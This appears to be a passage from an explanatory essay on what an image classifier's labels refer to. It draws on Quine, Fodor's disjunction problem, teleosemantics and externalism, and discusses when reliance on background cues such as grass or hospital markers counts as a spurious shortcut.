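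People can also change their standard of similarity. In another passage from "Natural Kinds", quoted in *evolution quotes quine on evolving similarity*, Quine describes a later, scientific sense in which things are similar if they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". For example, a whale looks more like a shark than like a cow, but biologists group it with the cow. A network that has only pictures and labels would have to learn this grouping from the labels.

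### What the label refers to

In the preface to *Word and Object*, Quine says that talk about reference makes sense when it concerns our own language. English speakers can say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, and developers can say that they use the label "cow" for cows. It is less clear whether "cow" still refers to cows when a classifier produces it in response to grass.

One answer is that the label means whatever makes the classifier produce it, so the older PASCAL VOC classifier's "horse" would mean something like "horse or source tag or hurdle". Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus came close to this view when they suggested that the tank detector was using a different definition.

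In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) explain why many philosophers reject this kind of answer, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work on mental states. Suppose that seeing a dog produces a certain pattern of activity in someone's brain, and that seeing a horse in poor light may produce the same pattern. If a pattern represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and the person who took the horse for a dog made no mistake. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, since a disjunction joins alternatives with "or".

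The same thing happens with a classifier. Suppose it labels 100 pictures "cow", of which 90 show cows, 8 show camels on grass and 2 show brown rocks. If the label means "cow", 90 of these answers are right. If it means "cow, or camel on grass, or brown rock", all 100 are. If we add another alternative to the definition whenever the classifier gives the label to a new kind of thing, it can never make a mistake.

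Fodor raised the further difficulty that a cause has causes of its own. Light from the dog forms an image in the eye before the brain responds, and it isn't obvious why the resulting brain state should represent the dog instead of the light. A classifier's "cow" label likewise depends directly on a pattern of pixels and only indirectly on an animal.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed one influential reply, known as teleosemantics. On this view, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, even if other things sometimes set it off. If a state's function is to indicate dogs, it still represents a dog when a horse triggers it in poor light. In animals, the function comes from evolution, because ancestors with that state used it successfully.

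Classifiers have not evolved, so it is not obvious that their states have functions. Landau and Keren illustrate this problem with a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, in which lightning strikes a swamp and accidentally creates an exact copy of a person. This "Swampman" has no evolutionary history, so on the classical version of the theory its states would represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states represent nothing definite at first, but argues that they can acquire content as it interacts with the world and learns from success and failure. If functions can come from learning and design as well as evolution, a classifier's states can have them too.

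For a classifier, however, learning and design can point to different functions. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, the training history doesn't show whether the function is to respond to the grass or to the animal. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, reports Fodor's similar complaint about teleosemantics in general, that functions leave content indeterminate. The design, though, favours the animal, because the developers built the program to find cows.

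Cappelen and Dever defend an externalist view, on which the content of an AI system's states depends partly on facts outside the system. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names, in which a name given to someone keeps referring to that person as others pick it up, even when a later speaker has mistaken beliefs about them. Cappelen and Dever remove the parts of this account that apply only to humans and extend it to AI. On their view, a detector's output can be about stop signs even when something else triggers it. They reject the view that the output means a huge disjunction of everything that triggers it.

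They also point out that the word "misclassification" presupposes that the output has content. A network's answer can be wrong only if the label means something that the picture fails to match. Worst-group accuracy depends on this too, because there would be no errors to count if "waterbird" meant whatever the network responded to.

But externalism doesn't help a developer predict those errors. The label "cow" can refer to cows in two classifiers because their developers introduced it in the same way, yet only one classifier may recognise a cow on a beach. To predict their behaviour, a developer needs to know which cues they respond to. The Dreyfus brothers' description is useful for that, even if it is a poor account of what the label refers to.

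According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Mandelkern and Linzen point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. They argue that a language model trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in much the same way. If they are right, the same might be true of CLIP, which learned from captions that people wrote. An ordinary classifier has a weaker connection to the community, since its labels are only codes.

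### Errors inside the network

A wrong label doesn't show that everything inside the network misrepresents the picture. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) considers a network that compares two shapes and almost always behaves like a simple algorithm for that task. If the network mislabels a pair of different shapes, it may be natural to say that part of it represents them as the same, and this may explain the mistake.

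On Waterbirds, the mistake often arises in the last layer, as the refitting experiments showed. When a network mislabels a gull on land as a landbird, an earlier layer may have encoded the bird well enough to classify it correctly.

Researchers need a theory of content to say what an internal feature represents. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts theories based on what causes a state with theories based on how the system uses it. Researchers can study use by changing a unit's activity and observing how the output changes. The two approaches might give different answers for the pneumonia classifier. Its score depended partly on which hospital took the X-ray, but a doctor who acted on the score would treat the patient for pneumonia.

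Researchers can examine a network's internal workings, which gives them evidence Quine's linguist doesn't have. This evidence can help them decide between "cow" and "grass", for example if they find a feature that responds to cows in any setting and strongly affects the label. It is unlikely to help them decide between "cow" and "undetached cow part", because pictures that activate a feature for one also contain the other, and changing the feature affects the same labels under either interpretation.

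### When context is good evidence

Surroundings often provide good evidence about an object, so relying on the background isn't always a fault. A farmer who sees a distant brown shape in a meadow may reasonably say "cow". The farmer is using the meadow as evidence and doesn't think "cow" means a meadow. If the shape turns out to be a horse, the farmer will take the word back.

A classifier that relies on the background is harder to defend when the object is clearly recognisable. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which the type of bird always matched the background. The networks could identify nearly all the birds on plain grey, but in whole pictures they often classified by the background instead of the bird.

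Whether developers should discourage the use of context depends on where they expect to use the classifier. Suppose again that the animal's visible features indicate the right label in 90% of pictures and the ground does so in 95%. If new pictures resemble the training set, a classifier that uses only the animal is 5 percentage points less accurate than one that uses the ground. If developers move the classifier to a place where the ground indicates the right label only half the time, the one that uses only the animal is 40 points more accurate. A developer who wants the highest expected accuracy should therefore prefer the classifier that uses only the animal if the chance of such a move is greater than 5/45, or about 11%.

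Bell and Wang argue more generally that a correlation is spurious only in relation to what someone wants a model to do. In the papers they reviewed, researchers want models to use correlations that are relevant to the task, that generalise to new data, that a human would use, or that do no harm.

All four standards would count against a pneumonia classifier that relied on the marker in the corner of an X-ray. The marker has nothing to do with the lungs, other hospitals may place it differently, no doctor would diagnose pneumonia from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient. In other cases, the standards conflict. If a classifier detected a disease from a faint pattern that no doctor had noticed, it would not be using a human method, but developers might be delighted because, as Bell and Wang point out, many of them are trying to build medical systems that do better than people.

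A correlation can also be stable but unwanted. Most nurses in the world are women, so an image generator that draws nearly all nurses as women reflects a real pattern, but people may still object that the images reinforce a stereotype. In CelebA, about 95% of the people with blond hair are women, and researchers call the link between hair colour and gender spurious partly because gender is a sensitive attribute. Bell and Wang think this link is unlikely to do much harm in how it portrays people.

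The standard of generalisation is incomplete unless we specify where the classifier has to work. Any correlation fails in some possible set of pictures, so no classifier can generalise to every set. Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely say which new conditions they have in mind. A test on photographs from another city may give a different result from a test on photographs from another continent.

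The list of available labels also affects what counts as relevant. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person posing with a fish they have caught. It is labelled "tench", the name of the fish, and ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person". The person is therefore background, and a classifier that uses the person to recognise the fish relies on a shortcut. If the label were "angler", the person would be the intended referent and the fish would be context.

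Even in Waterbirds, treating the background as irrelevant is a choice. A birdwatcher would consider the habitat useful evidence of whether a bird is a waterbird. Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task by making the scenery the label and the bird the shortcut. If every bird matches its background, the original and reversed tasks can use the same training pictures, divided into the same two classes. Only the developers' purpose then determines whether the bird or the background is the shortcut.
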